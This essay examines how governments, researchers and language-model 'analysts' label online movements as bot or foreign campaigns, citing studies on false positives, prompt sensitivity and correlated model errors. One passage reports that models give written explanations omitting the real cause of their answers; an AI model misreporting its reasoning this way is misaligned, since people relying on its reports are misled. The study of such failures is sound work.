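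In January 2018, supporters of President Trump used the hashtag #ReleaseTheMemo to demand the release of a classified memo in which congressional Republicans accused the FBI of abusing its surveillance powers. The hashtag rose to the top of the Hamilton 68 dashboard, run by the Alliance for Securing Democracy. On 23 January two senior Democrats, Senator Dianne Feinstein and Representative Adam Schiff, wrote to Twitter and Facebook asking them to investigate urgently. They cited the Alliance as saying that accounts linked to Russian influence operations had immediately taken up the campaign.

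Twitter's staff had already begun to doubt this. The journalist Matt Taibbi published extracts from their internal emails in January 2023 as part of the "Twitter Files". Yoel Roth, who later led the company's trust and safety team, had looked at the accounts behind the first 50 tweets with the hashtag and found no sign that any were affiliated with Russia. Twitter had also reconstructed Hamilton 68's list from the dashboard's requests to Twitter's data service. According to Taibbi, the list contained 644 accounts. Of these, 36 were registered in Russia, and many of those were connected to the state broadcaster RT.

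Few of the accounts were registered in Russia, but some of the others may also have been run from there, because troll farms try to hide where they are. Taibbi also chose which emails to publish. But Roth and his colleagues could see login data that the Alliance could not, and they concluded that the list contained many genuine, right-leaning users.

The Alliance replied that it had always said some accounts belonged to real people, and that journalists and politicians had ignored its explanations. The record partly supports this. In February 2018 Clint Watts, one of the dashboard's creators, told BuzzFeed News that he was "not convinced on this bot thing" and that some of the accounts belonged to people who were passionate about promoting Russia. In 2019 the Alliance replaced the dashboard with one that tracks openly identified state officials and media.

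The reply doesn't address the main problem, which is that the dashboard could not distinguish Russian involvement from American enthusiasm. Suppose that 500 of the 600 accounts belonged to ordinary Trump supporters and 40% of such supporters used the hashtag. It would appear on 200 of the monitored accounts even if no Russian had used it. To learn anything about Russia's role, the Alliance would have had to compare the accounts with those of equally active Trump supporters who had no suspected connection to Russia. Nobody outside the Alliance could make that comparison either, because the Alliance kept its list secret.

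### Governments that blamed protests on bots

A government facing protests has an obvious reason to blame them on foreigners or machines, and it can sometimes find real evidence of both.

On 11 July 2021, Cubans marched in San Antonio de los Baños, a town near Havana, and protests spread across the country within hours. Bruno Rodríguez, the foreign minister, blamed an online campaign directed from the United States around the hashtag #SOSCuba. The government's case drew on an analysis by Julián Macías Tovar, a Spanish researcher. He had found an account in Spain that posted more than a thousand tweets with the hashtag on 10 and 11 July, sometimes at five retweets per second, and many other newly created accounts.

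Five retweets a second is good evidence that software ran that account. The new accounts are weaker evidence. Neither finding shows that anyone in San Antonio de los Baños marched because of a tweet. Cubans had been living with power cuts and shortages of food and medicine while Covid infections rose, and Reuters later traced the call for the first march to a local Facebook group. The authorities cut off much of the country's internet access on the day of the protests, which suggests they thought social media was helping people organize. It probably was, but genuine protesters need to communicate too.

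The Cuban government was running fake accounts of its own. In February 2023, Meta announced that it had removed hundreds of Facebook and Instagram accounts and pages that it linked to the government. They had used fake personas to praise the government and attack its critics. Concluding that everybody who defended the government online was fake would be just as wrong. But the consequences were far worse for the protesters, because Cuban courts sent hundreds of them to prison.

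The Mexican government made a more detailed case about a march held on 15 November 2025 in the name of "Generation Z". Before the march, President Claudia Sheinbaum said that people abroad and bots were promoting it. A government fact-checking unit told her morning press conference that the online campaign had cost more than 90 million pesos (about $5 million). The unit pointed to TikTok accounts and Facebook pages, some of them new, that had promoted the march, and said that opposition figures and right-wing networks abroad were involved.

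About 17,000 people marched in Mexico City, by the authorities' own count. Many were angry about violent crime, particularly the murder two weeks earlier of Carlos Manzo, the mayor of Uruapan, who had demanded tougher action against the cartels. But the government had a point about the label, as the march's promoters may well have exaggerated young people's role in it. Reporters saw many older people and opposition supporters in the crowd, and some young activists had disowned the march beforehand.

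Even if the estimate of 90 million pesos is right, it measures what the promoters spent, not how many people came because of the spending. The size of the crowd doesn't show this either, since advertising can bring out people who are already angry. Asking a random sample of the marchers how they heard about the event and whether they had protested before would have given a better idea of the campaign's effect than counting the accounts that promoted it.

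## Language models as analysts of online movements

People can now use an LLM analyst to get an answer faster than by interviewing marchers. This is a large language model, alone or with tools, that reads posts and network data and reports who is behind the posts.

Suppose that tenants in several cities stop paying rent in the same week, and a newspaper asks an LLM analyst whether a foreign government is behind the strike. The analyst might work like this:

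1. It collects posts that contain the strike's hashtags.
2. It sorts the posts into themes.
3. It labels each account as genuine, suspicious or part of an operation.
4. It reads the scores that other tools, such as a bot classifier, have given the accounts.
5. It searches the web for reports about the strike and its organizers.
6. It writes a finding.

Like any collection by hashtag, the first step misses the tenants' phone calls and group chats. Each later step can add errors, and the newspaper's question can cause one before the work begins.

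### Questions that presuppose a campaign

In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Influence Campaigns in Social Media*, Luceri, Boniardi and Ferrara (2023) asked Llama 2, an early open model from Meta, whether single tweets were part of an influence campaign. Some tweets came from accounts in four known operations and the rest from ordinary users. The researchers asked the question in three ways: alone, after a long definition of influence campaigns supplied by ChatGPT, and with one example of each kind of tweet.

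| What the model received | Campaign tweets caught | Precision | Ordinary tweets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 56% | 17% | about 57% |
| The question and a definition | 96% | 14% | about 96% |
| The question and two examples | 0% | 0% | almost none |

The last column is calculated from the published averages. None of the three versions told the two kinds of tweet apart better than chance. The definition made the model answer yes to nearly everything, and the examples made it answer no. Changing "influence campaign" to "InfoOps campaign" in the bare question cut the share of campaign tweets caught from 56% to 36%.

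Llama 2 is far weaker than current models. The task may also have been impossible for many tweets, because the researchers counted everything an operation's account posted as part of the campaign. A careful person would often have said they couldn't tell, but the model had to answer "True" or "False".

Developers can choose a bad prompt without noticing. *Network-informed Prompt Engineering against Organized Astroturf Campaigns under Extreme Class Imbalance* (2025) uses a model to decide whether the way a tweet spread shows a coordinated disinformation campaign. It proposes choosing the prompt by recall (another name for sensitivity) or F1, because finding campaigns is the main concern. In the Llama 2 test, a developer using either measure would choose the version with the definition, even though it wrongly flagged nearly every ordinary tweet. Its F1 was 23.9%, compared with 23.0% for the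 other version.

A prompt can also describe innocent people badly. Liu, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns*, asked a model to distinguish ordinary users from accounts run by information operations. They told it that ordinary users also post about unrelated personal or general topics, while operation accounts are often more single-minded. Many committed activists post only about their cause and would fit the second description better. The prompt did include a useful warning that operation accounts are rare.

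### Labels that change with the instructions

An LLM analyst that sorts posts into themes may have to create the themes first. Ichikawa and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to do both in their study of Chinese-language accounts. The model wrote labels for 750 clusters of posts, merged them into nine categories, and later assigned individual texts to those categories. The researchers warn that the last step cannot reveal a mistake in the categories, because the same model had derived them from the same posts. In the rent strike, a model that had created the theme "coordinated attacks on landlords" would keep filing tenants' complaints under it.

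Ichikawa and colleagues also measured how consistent the model's labels were across runs. Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.53 between two runs with the first set of instructions. It rose to 0.66 after they separated two questions that the instructions had combined (what a text was about, and whether it was a mass-produced template) and removed a "mixed" option. They also rewrote definitions that depended on an author's intent, so that the model had to judge only what was visible in the text. This change matters for studying movements because a coordinated operation differs from a crowd in its intent, which is rarely visible in a post.

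Small errors in a language model's labels can reverse a study's conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science datasets with 18 language models. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, and compared the results with those from human labels. Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases, and labels from the smallest models did so in about half. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one.

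None of these tasks was about coordination, so the study applies to movements only by analogy. But an analyst might ask whether foreign accounts frame a rent strike in more hostile terms than local ones do. Framing was among the tasks with the most errors, with error rates above 65% for some models and prompts, compared with about 5% for detecting humour.

Rewording the prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in error that Baumann and colleagues could account for, so no style of prompt was reliably safer. But rewording could still change the answer to a particular question. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, someone could produce a "significant" one 94% of the time by choosing among the models and prompts. An official who wanted to find foreign interference could keep rewording the prompt until the software reported it, then publish only that result.

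The order of the material can also affect a model's answers. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) gave two early models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when another answer was right, and their written explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. An LLM analyst that had just labelled 20 accounts suspicious might likewise label the next one suspicious because of the earlier labels, but give an unrelated reason.

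Different models may also err in opposite directions. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose corresponding author works at Google, describes a study in which some models, including Flan-T5, labelled too few posts as abusive, while others, including GPT-3.5, labelled too many. The study attributed the excess to safety training that encouraged caution. Models might be similarly overcautious about influence operations, but this evidence comes from older models labelling abuse.

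Dialect is another source of error. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and standard American English and asked them to judge the speakers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials. Nobody seems to have checked whether models also consider these speakers more likely to be fake.

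Irony can be even harder to judge from a single post. An opponent of a data centre who writes "still waiting for my cheque from Beijing" is mocking the accusation that China funds the opposition. A model given only that sentence and asked about Chinese funding could record it as an admission.

### Scores and sources taken on trust

A bot classifier may give a real user a high score because she posts a hundred times a day. If an LLM analyst then lists both the score and her posting rate as grounds for suspicion, it has counted one fact twice. Nobody seems to have measured how often models accept a wrong score from another tool.

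False attributions of coordination may not affect all political perspectives equally. For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran. They added campaigns written by a language model, so they knew which messages belonged to those campaigns. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or synchronized posting failed once a campaign reworded its messages, staggered them or dropped the links. A detector that compared meaning across languages could still find the loud campaigns, but its false positives were unevenly distributed across political perspectives. An LLM analyst that relied on this detector's scores would start out biased against some perspectives.

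A web search can make one repeated mistake look like several confirmations. Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* describes posts on X that then claimed Russian-run accounts had gone quiet among supporters of the German party AfD, the British party Reform UK and President Trump. Six of the posts drew 6.3 million views in total. The most frequently cited chart measured automated web traffic from Yandex's network, not social media accounts. That traffic comes mainly from the software that indexes pages for Yandex's search engine.

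A Czech member of the European Parliament posted another chart, with no named source, that appeared to show activity around AfD collapsing. The next day the newspaper Le Parisien repeated his claim. An LLM analyst that searched the web that evening would have found a politician, a national newspaper and two charts, all apparently supporting the same claim. Graphika counted the posts and found that AfD communities had published 40,365 on the Sunday in question, 4% fewer than the 42,040 a week earlier. Their Sunday totals had moved by as much as 38% in the previous 11 weeks.

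Some AI search tools cite pages that don't exist. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025), in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, gave eight of these tools excerpts from news articles and asked each to identify the article and link to it. More than 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong, and 154 of the 200 links from one tool, Grok 3, led to error pages. These tools have since changed a good deal. Readers can easily catch an invented link by clicking on it, but it takes them longer to discover that a real article doesn't support the claim it is cited for.

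### Findings that sound more certain than the evidence

A language model analyzing the rent strike might report that dozens of accounts posted the same message "within two minutes of one another". This sounds damning to a reader who doesn't know how quickly messages are normally forwarded. In Telegram data that Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected from channels not chosen for signs of coordination, about one in ten forwarded messages appeared within roughly two minutes of the original.

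Identifying a culprit requires more evidence than posts alone provide. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes how security analysts attribute hacking by combining context and behaviour with technical traces, such as shared network addresses, reused code and common domain registrations. An LLM analyst that has only public posts will have little of this evidence, but it can still name a government as the culprit.

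Models have misidentified hacking groups even when somebody else had already done the attribution. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) gave three leading models of 2024 350 security reports, averaging about 3,000 words, and asked which hacking group each report was about. The models were right 87% to 89% of the time. Reports often mention other groups that have used similar methods, and the researchers think this confused the models. A model analyzing a rent strike could make the same kind of mistake if it had just read several articles about Russian operations.

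Given only a group's name and a description, the models correctly recalled its country 70% to 78% of the time. Mezzi and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's confidence with its accuracy. For countries, the two differed by 19 percentage points on average, and by 38 after the researchers added examples to the prompt. The study is about reading reports and recalling facts, not about movements, but its results still make it risky to treat a model's stated confidence as a probability.

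Current models know much more, but some still guess when they don't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. This figure excludes the questions it got right, so it is not the share of all its answers that were wrong. An earlier post by the firm, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

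These results also apply to movements only by analogy. The test used questions with known answers, but public data may not show who is behind a movement. Willingness to leave a question open therefore probably matters even more for an LLM analyst than it did in the test. The range from 4% to 59% suggests that the choice of model matters a lot.

### Tests on known accounts

Early results for bot detection depended heavily on training. In *What Does the Bot Say?*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested three models on two standard collections of Twitter accounts. Given 16 labelled examples and only the text of an account's posts, ChatGPT was right 57% of the time on the older collection. After the researchers trained it on 1,000 labelled accounts and combined its judgements of text, profile and network, it was right 90% of the time on that collection and 77% on the newer one, more accurate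 than every earlier detector in the comparison.

But they trained and tested it on accounts from the same collections, and Hays and colleagues had found that such tests are a poor guide to performance on other accounts. La Gatta and colleagues tried language models, without training them for the task, on a set of accounts from their experimental network, about half of them bots. One model from Mistral caught 95% of the bots, but its precision was 0.51, so it flagged people about as often as bots. A smaller Mistral model caught only 9% of the bots.

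The test closest to a real movement is by Liu and colleagues. They used accounts that Twitter had linked to state operations, together with ordinary users who had posted the same hashtags at the same time. As one of their comparisons, they had an open model from OpenAI judge each account's posts and flagged accounts whose posts mostly looked like part of an operation. These are the results for three of the five operations:

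| Operation | Accounts in it | Ordinary accounts | Precision | Recall | Ordinary accounts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 537 | 28,445 | 12% | 66% | about 9% |
| Russia | 2,830 | 20,961 | 21% | 29% | about 15% |
| Egypt | 219 | 242 | 69% | 86% | about 35% |

The last column is again a calculation from the published figures, and for Egypt it rests on only about 24 ordinary accounts in the test set. The model wrongly flagged the largest share of ordinary people in the Egypt data. Its precision was still highest there because nearly half of the accounts belonged to the operation. At the error rate for China, the model would flag around 900 people in a genuine movement of 10,000.

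This test still covers accounts rather than whole movements. No published study appears to have tested an LLM analyst on whole movements known to be genuine and counted how many it labeled coordinated campaigns, so its false positive rate for movements is unknown.

### Ten reports that agree

If a newspaper doubts a language model's first finding and runs the analysis ten times, the runs are likely to make the same mistakes because they share the same training, posts and question. Agreement among the answers may therefore give the newspaper false confidence.

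Suppose each report estimates the share of fake accounts in the rent strike, and the errors of any two reports have a correlation of r. Averaging n such reports reduces the error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten reports with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 10 ÷ 8.2, or about 1.2, independent reports. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. If the correlation were 0.2, ten reports would be equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones.

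The effect on yes-or-no verdicts is similar. Suppose one movement in 100 is really a campaign, and each report flags 90% of campaigns and 5% of genuine movements. A single report that flags the strike as a campaign is right about 15% of the time. Suppose also that all ten copies repeat one verdict in 80% of cases and produce independent verdicts in the other 20%, which gives a correlation of 0.8. If all ten flag the strike, they are right about 17% of the time. If the ten reports were fully independent, their agreement would make a campaign almost certain.

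The 0.8 figure is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured the correlation for findings about movements. Agreement between detectors can mean little. In La Gatta and colleagues' study, the Mistral model that flagged nearly everybody agreed with a different kind of detector on 95% of accounts because that detector flagged everybody.

Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one popular set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Calling a group involved in the movement, such as a tenants' association, would probably help more than adding ten models, because it provides evidence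 that none of the models has seen.

### Cheap analysis of many movements

Human investigators have to choose their cases, and they usually choose ones that already look suspicious. Software can check every trending hashtag. In the following invented example, investigators and software each catch 90% of campaigns and wrongly flag 5% of genuine movements.

| | People check 50 suspicious movements | Software checks 10,000 movements |
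|---|---|---|
| Real campaigns among them | 20 | 100 |
| Campaigns found | 18 | 90 |
| Genuine movements wrongly flagged | 1 or 2 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 92% | 15% |

The software finds 72 more campaigns, which benefits the people those campaigns would have deceived, but it also wrongly flags nearly 500 genuine movements. Its flags are less reliable than the investigators' because it doesn't start with suspicious cases.

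Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If software checks one genuine movement every week, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. The real figure would be lower, because the same software tends to give the same result on similar posts. But a movement's posts change as it grows, and an opponent who runs the checks can publish after a single alarm.

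The people who used to review such alarms may not have time to read 585 reports. If they read only the summaries, they could give more attention to the most fluent reports than to the best supported ones.

### How models could reduce false accusations

The best argument for LLM analysts is that many of the mistakes made with older tools came from misreading posts or missing their context. Botometer's users counted people as vaccine bots when those people had shared an appeal for a blood donor for a sick dog. Vargas and colleagues' classifier mistook members of Congress reacting to the State of the Union address for a disinformation campaign. A model that can read the posts and look up the date should avoid both errors, and one with information about how K-pop fans behave can identify a new album as a possible reason for a burst of identical titles.

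Kath and colleagues make a similar case for content moderation. They argue that older classifiers often miss sarcasm and cultural context, while language models can interpret a platform's written policy and apply it to a difficult post. They suggest using the large models only for difficult posts, because running them on every post would be slow and expensive. Models can also summarize evidence for human reviewers and draft explanations for users who want to appeal. An organizer can dispute a suspension more easily with a list of the posts that led to it than with only a score. The list would need checking, because the reasons a model gives may not be the ones behind its decision.

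Language models may also help analysts who don't know a movement's language. A reporter who doesn't know Persian cannot easily tell a common slogan from suspiciously repeated text, but a model can translate the posts and explain where the slogan comes from. In *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, however, Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 215 papers from 2019 to 2024 and identified detection across languages as a critical gap. Models have improved since then, but an organization would need to test them in the language of the movement it wants to study.

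A language model could be most useful for reviewing accounts that another tool has flagged. In the earlier example of 100,000 accounts, a detector flagged 900 fake accounts and 4,950 genuine ones, so about 15% of the flags were right. Suppose a language model reviews all 5,850 and clears 80% of the genuine accounts, but also 10% of the fakes. That leaves 810 fakes and 990 genuine accounts, so 45% of the remaining flags are right. If the model sees the detector's scores and relies on them, so that it clears only 20% of the genuine accounts and still clears 10% of the fakes, about 17% of the remaining flags are right.

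The 80% is a guess, but there is some evidence that language models add information. Liu and colleagues found that a language model alone ranked accounts only a little better than chance. Adding it to a model of posting times raised the average score across the five operations from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale where random scores get 0.23 and a perfect ranking gets 1. On the China accounts, the combined system had a precision of 84%, though it missed about half of the operation. Most of the combined system's performance probably comes from the timing model.

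Training on accounts from the setting under study helps too. It raised the F1 score of one model that La Gatta and colleagues tested, a large version of Llama 3.1, from 0.48 to 0.75. In the study by Baumann and colleagues, 100 human labels used alone gave false positives about 10% of the time. Adding the models' labels without a statistical correction raised the rate to between 30% and 40%. People who use an LLM analyst could therefore do a small part of the work by hand and check the LLM's answer against it.

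Nearly all of these tests used models that are smaller or older than the best ones now available, so current models would probably make fewer reading mistakes. But they would still lack some of the evidence needed to identify coordination. The misspelled pro-Pahlavi hashtag, for example, could have come from a group chat or a command centre, and the posts alone don't show which. In such cases, a better model reduces false accusations only if it classifies the posts as consistent with both explanations.

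### Commercial products

Companies already sell this kind of analysis. Graphika advertises "Decision Agents" as "AI-powered intelligence for faster, smarter decisions" on the same page as its Yandex article. The article carefully compares the AfD figures with normal weekly variation and explains what the viral chart had measured, but it doesn't attribute that work to the agents. The advertisement gives no false positive rate for the agents. Cyabra's claim about replies in the Georgia governor's race also reached viewers without an error rate.

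A company may have tested its product privately and gotten good results. Customers still need to know how often the product labels a genuine movement a coordinated campaign, and they cannot learn that from a record of the operations it has found.

Simulated movements would be an easy way to find out, since the company would know that nobody had coordinated them. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a similar simulation, in which language models played the Telegram channels. It matched the daily rise and fall of real activity quite well, but its ordinary messages were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones, and every detector they tried on it failed.

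## What should be shown before a movement is called coordinated

In October 2026, viral posts on X claimed that Ukraine's drone strikes on Yandex's data centres had silenced Russian bots among supporters of the AfD, Reform UK and President Trump. If so, Russia had been running a noticeable share of those movements' accounts.

Politicians took seriously the claim that strikes on Yandex had crippled pro-Kremlin bots. In *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence*, Allnutt (2026) quotes the Ukrainian president telling a conference in Warsaw that there was "less hate" on social media because there were fewer bots. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex's data centers* that Lithuania's prime minister wanted more such strikes to protect elections.

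Graphika's count of AfD-related posts fell only 4% from one Sunday to the next, compared with earlier Sunday-to-Sunday changes of up to 38%. The number of active accounts barely changed, from 1,037 to 1,022. The most cited chart measured Yandex's web crawlers. One version, with 674,000 views, placed Reform UK's logo beside the chart, although the chart contained no data about the party. In *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, an analysis from the German research centre CeMAS, Holnburger (2026) also concluded that the chart provided no information about bots on social media.

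Graphika sells this kind of analysis, and its article invites readers to book a demonstration. Outsiders cannot repeat its count without its maps of online communities. Graphika's figures rule out a collapse in posting, but they cannot rule out a small loss, and neither could anyone else's count. If Russian accounts had written 10% of the posts and all of them had stopped, the total would have fallen by about 10%, much less than the largest of those earlier changes.

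Other researchers got mixed results on whether the drone strikes on Yandex data centres slowed Russian bots. The monitoring company LetsData found that Russia-linked bot networks kept their usual weekly rhythm (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*). But CAT-UA, a Ukrainian group, found that on two days when strikes halted data centres, pro-Kremlin messaging fell on three of the five topics it tracked. *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?* (Vivdych, 2026) calls these indirect signs of a partial dip. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, reported a sharp drop in the activity of suspicious accounts on Facebook and Telegram, according to *На що вплинули удари по дата-центрах російського Яндексу*.

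These findings may all be right. Graphika saw its clearest declines in Russian-speaking communities, so some pro-Kremlin activity may have dropped while the AfD's supporters carried on as before. The Ukrainian findings don't show that those supporters were Russian.

### Evidence that matches the claim

The Yandex chart was accurate, but people used it to support a claim about something else. Analysts can guard against this by writing down the claim before they collect data. They should specify the accounts, the period, and whether they mean the accounts are automated, coordinated, inauthentic, led or sponsored. They should also say what result would count against the claim.

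In the rent strike example, a finding might read: "Forty accounts very likely copied their posts from one text. We do not know who wrote it. Our sample contains about 10,000 accounts, and this finding does not apply to the rest." The main drawback of this requirement is that a newspaper would struggle to make a headline out of such a finding. Analysts who compete for attention or contracts will be tempted to write "coordinated campaign targets landlords" instead.

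Covert operations may leave only indirect evidence, so requiring a direct match could leave investigators with nothing to report. They can use indirect evidence if they explain each step of their reasoning. For example, someone who thinks that a fall in crawler traffic indicates a fall in bot activity could check whether both fell during past outages at Yandex.

A claim about unusual similarity or a sudden change also needs a null model. For the Yandex claim, this could be as simple as comparing one Sunday with earlier Sundays. Suppose posting on any topic is as likely to fall as to rise on a given day. Each topic then has a one-in-four chance of falling on two given days, and at least three topics out of five will do so about 10% of the time. The number of topics that fell would therefore not be strong evidence by itself, though CAT-UA's result could still be strong evidence if the falls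 were unusually large.

The null model for a protest should come from other protests, because any protest looks abnormal compared with an ordinary week. Such data may not exist for a new movement, in which case analysts should give no verdict, as Guo and colleagues advise. Analysts should also decide what counts as abnormal before they look at which accounts took part, so that their suspicion of an account cannot affect the standard.

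### Three hundred genuine movements

A company that sells a detector should know how often the detector mistakes a genuine movement for a coordinated campaign. To find out, the company has to run it on movements it knows are genuine, including hard negatives such as protest days, fan campaigns and diaspora groups.

Suppose the company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its detector misjudges fewer than 1% of genuine movements. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of getting n movements right in a row would be 0.99^n. The company needs enough movements to make such a run unlikely:

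0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

It therefore needs 299 movements and no errors. If it makes an error, it needs a larger test to support the same conclusion.

| Errors in the test | Genuine movements needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The detector's true error rate has to be well below 1% for it to have a good chance of passing. At 0.5%, it will classify 299 movements without an error only about 22% of the time. At 0.1%, it will do so about 74% of the time.

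These numbers refer to movements, not accounts. A company that tests 300,000 accounts from three protests has tested three movements, because whatever makes the detector misclassify one protester will probably make it misclassify thousands of others at the same march. Testing the same movement every week for six years would not give 300 independent results either. Vargas and colleagues used four legitimate communities in their study of disinformation campaigns. Even if their classifier had made no mistakes on them, the result would have been compatible with an error rate of up to 53% on other communities.

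Somebody also has to interview organizers and contact a sample of participants to establish that the 300 movements are genuine. At three working days per movement, this would take one person about four years. That is expensive for a university group but not for a large platform, and several companies could share the cost of a common collection of movements. They would need to keep part of it secret, or developers would tune their detectors to it.

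Genuine movements can contain fake accounts, as Black Lives Matter did in 2016. Anyone testing a detector should therefore label the claim that a movement contains a few automated accounts separately from the claim that a sponsor directs it. In a genuine movement, the first claim may be correct, but the second is wrong.

The choice of movements in the test matters as much as the number. If a detector wrongly called 2% of protest days coordinated but made no errors on gardening clubs, a test with equal numbers of both would show an average error rate of 1%. The company should report results separately for hard negatives, the uncoordinated movements that are easily mistaken for coordinated ones, and it would need about 300 of these to make the same claim about them.

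The test should also include real or planted campaigns, since a detector that never flags anything would pass a test on genuine movements alone. The test needs far fewer campaigns than genuine movements to give a useful result. If the detector catches 14 campaigns out of 14, we can be 95% confident that it catches more than 80% of campaigns like them.

### From an error rate to a public accusation

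A 1% false positive rate for movements would be a great improvement, but it would not justify a public accusation. If 1% of the movements that the software checks are really campaigns, and it catches 90% of them, only about 48% of its alarms will be right. The figure is 8% if one movement in 1,000 is a campaign and 91% if one in ten is.

Companies can report precision even though nobody knows the true base rate. They can calculate precision for several plausible base rates, as in the previous paragraph, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the assumption.

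If 1% of movements are coordinated, a detector needs a false positive rate of about 0.1% for 90% of its alarms to be right. Demonstrating a rate that low would require testing it on nearly 3,000 genuine movements without an error. I doubt anyone will assemble such a test soon, so no one should call a movement a campaign based on software alone.

Independent evidence is an easier way to become confident that an alarm is right. Suppose investigators find payments from a sponsor to the people running the main accounts, and such payments are 20 times as likely in a campaign as in a genuine movement. If the alarm was 48% likely to be right before they looked, it is now about 95% likely. Running the same software again would add much less, because it would probably repeat any mistake.

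### Results by community, and TeleTwin

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured some of these differences in TeleTwin by planting invented campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels among real Telegram posts. Each channel imitated the style of a real one, published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, and added one or four posts promoting a fictional claim, such as a rumour about a new humanitarian corridor.

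The researchers set each detector to catch 80% of the campaign channels and counted how many real channels it wrongly flagged. A detector that compared the meaning of posts wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of real channels when the campaign channels promoted the claim four times a day. It wrongly flagged 16.6% when they promoted the claim once a day, in vague terms and each in its own voice. An analyst who inspected the ten most suspicious channels would typically have found at most one campaign channel.

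The errors also depended on a channel's perspective. The table compares that quiet campaign with another test, in which a detector compared the wording of posts during the first two weeks of the Israel-Iran war.

| Real channels | Wrongly flagged by meaning, quiet campaign | Wrongly flagged by wording, during the war |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregators of open-source reports | 29% | 56% |
| Palestinian and Arab | 2% | 8% |
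| Israeli | 0% | 62.5% |

Only eight of the channels were Israeli, so the first test's result of zero false accusations among them is compatible with a true error rate of about 30%. Had the researchers run only that test, they could have concluded that Israeli channels were safe from false accusations. To show that a detector's error rate is below 1% in each of ten languages, a company would need to test about 300 genuine movements per language. A more realistic requirement is to publish the number tested in each language and make no claim about languages with too few.

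Antonakaki and Ioannidis counted every flagged real channel as "wrongly flagged", but some were state outlets or repeated one another's reports, and a few may really have been coordinating. The planted campaigns were simpler than real operations, whose operators can spend years building up accounts. The data included so few Israeli channels because it covered only English and Russian.

TeleTwin also includes a full simulation in which a language model runs 100 channels. Its advantage is that the researchers know who coordinated with whom. But on the first day of the war, posts about the conflict rose to 10.6 times their usual level on the real channels and only 2.2 times on the simulated ones. Because the simulation underestimates the busiest days, it is a poor substitute for real protest days in a test of false positives. The simulated channels' posts were also so similar that every detector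 failed.

In the simulation, some channels that could see a planted campaign began repeating its claims in their own words. In each of two runs, 11 of the roughly 65 outside channels that the detector wrongly flagged had done this. This result is worth checking elsewhere because it suggests that a detector may confuse the people a campaign has persuaded with the people who run it. Similarity between posts cannot separate the two groups.

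### Tests for LLM analysts

TeleTwin tested conventional detectors, so we can't infer from it how an LLM analyst would perform. But the same method would work for testing one. Testers could plant campaigns in the posts of some genuine movements, leave others untouched, and ask the model to report on all of them. They could then make changes that should not affect the answer and check whether it stays the same.

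| Test | What the testers do | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Swap sides | Give the movement the opposite politics and keep the behaviour the same | The verdict changes |
| Reorder | Present the same evidence in several random orders | The verdict depends on what comes first |
| Remove scores | Leave out the scores from bot detectors, or replace them with random ones | The verdict follows the random scores |
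| Repeat | Run the same analysis many times | The verdict varies, or it is consistently wrong |
| Plant campaigns | Add known campaigns to some genuine movements | The model misses them or calls the whole movement fake |
| Score blind | Hide from the graders which movements contain campaigns | The grades change when the graders know |

Suppose the testers swap the politics of 100 movements and 12 verdicts change. If the model has no political bias, each change is equally likely to go in either direction. If ten of the 12 changes make left-wing movements look more suspicious, the probability of a split at least that uneven in either direction is

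2 × (66 + 12 + 1) ÷ 2^12 ≈ 0.039

This would be fairly good evidence of bias. Even if the changes were evenly split, a model that reversed its classification of 12% of movements because of their politics would be unreliable.

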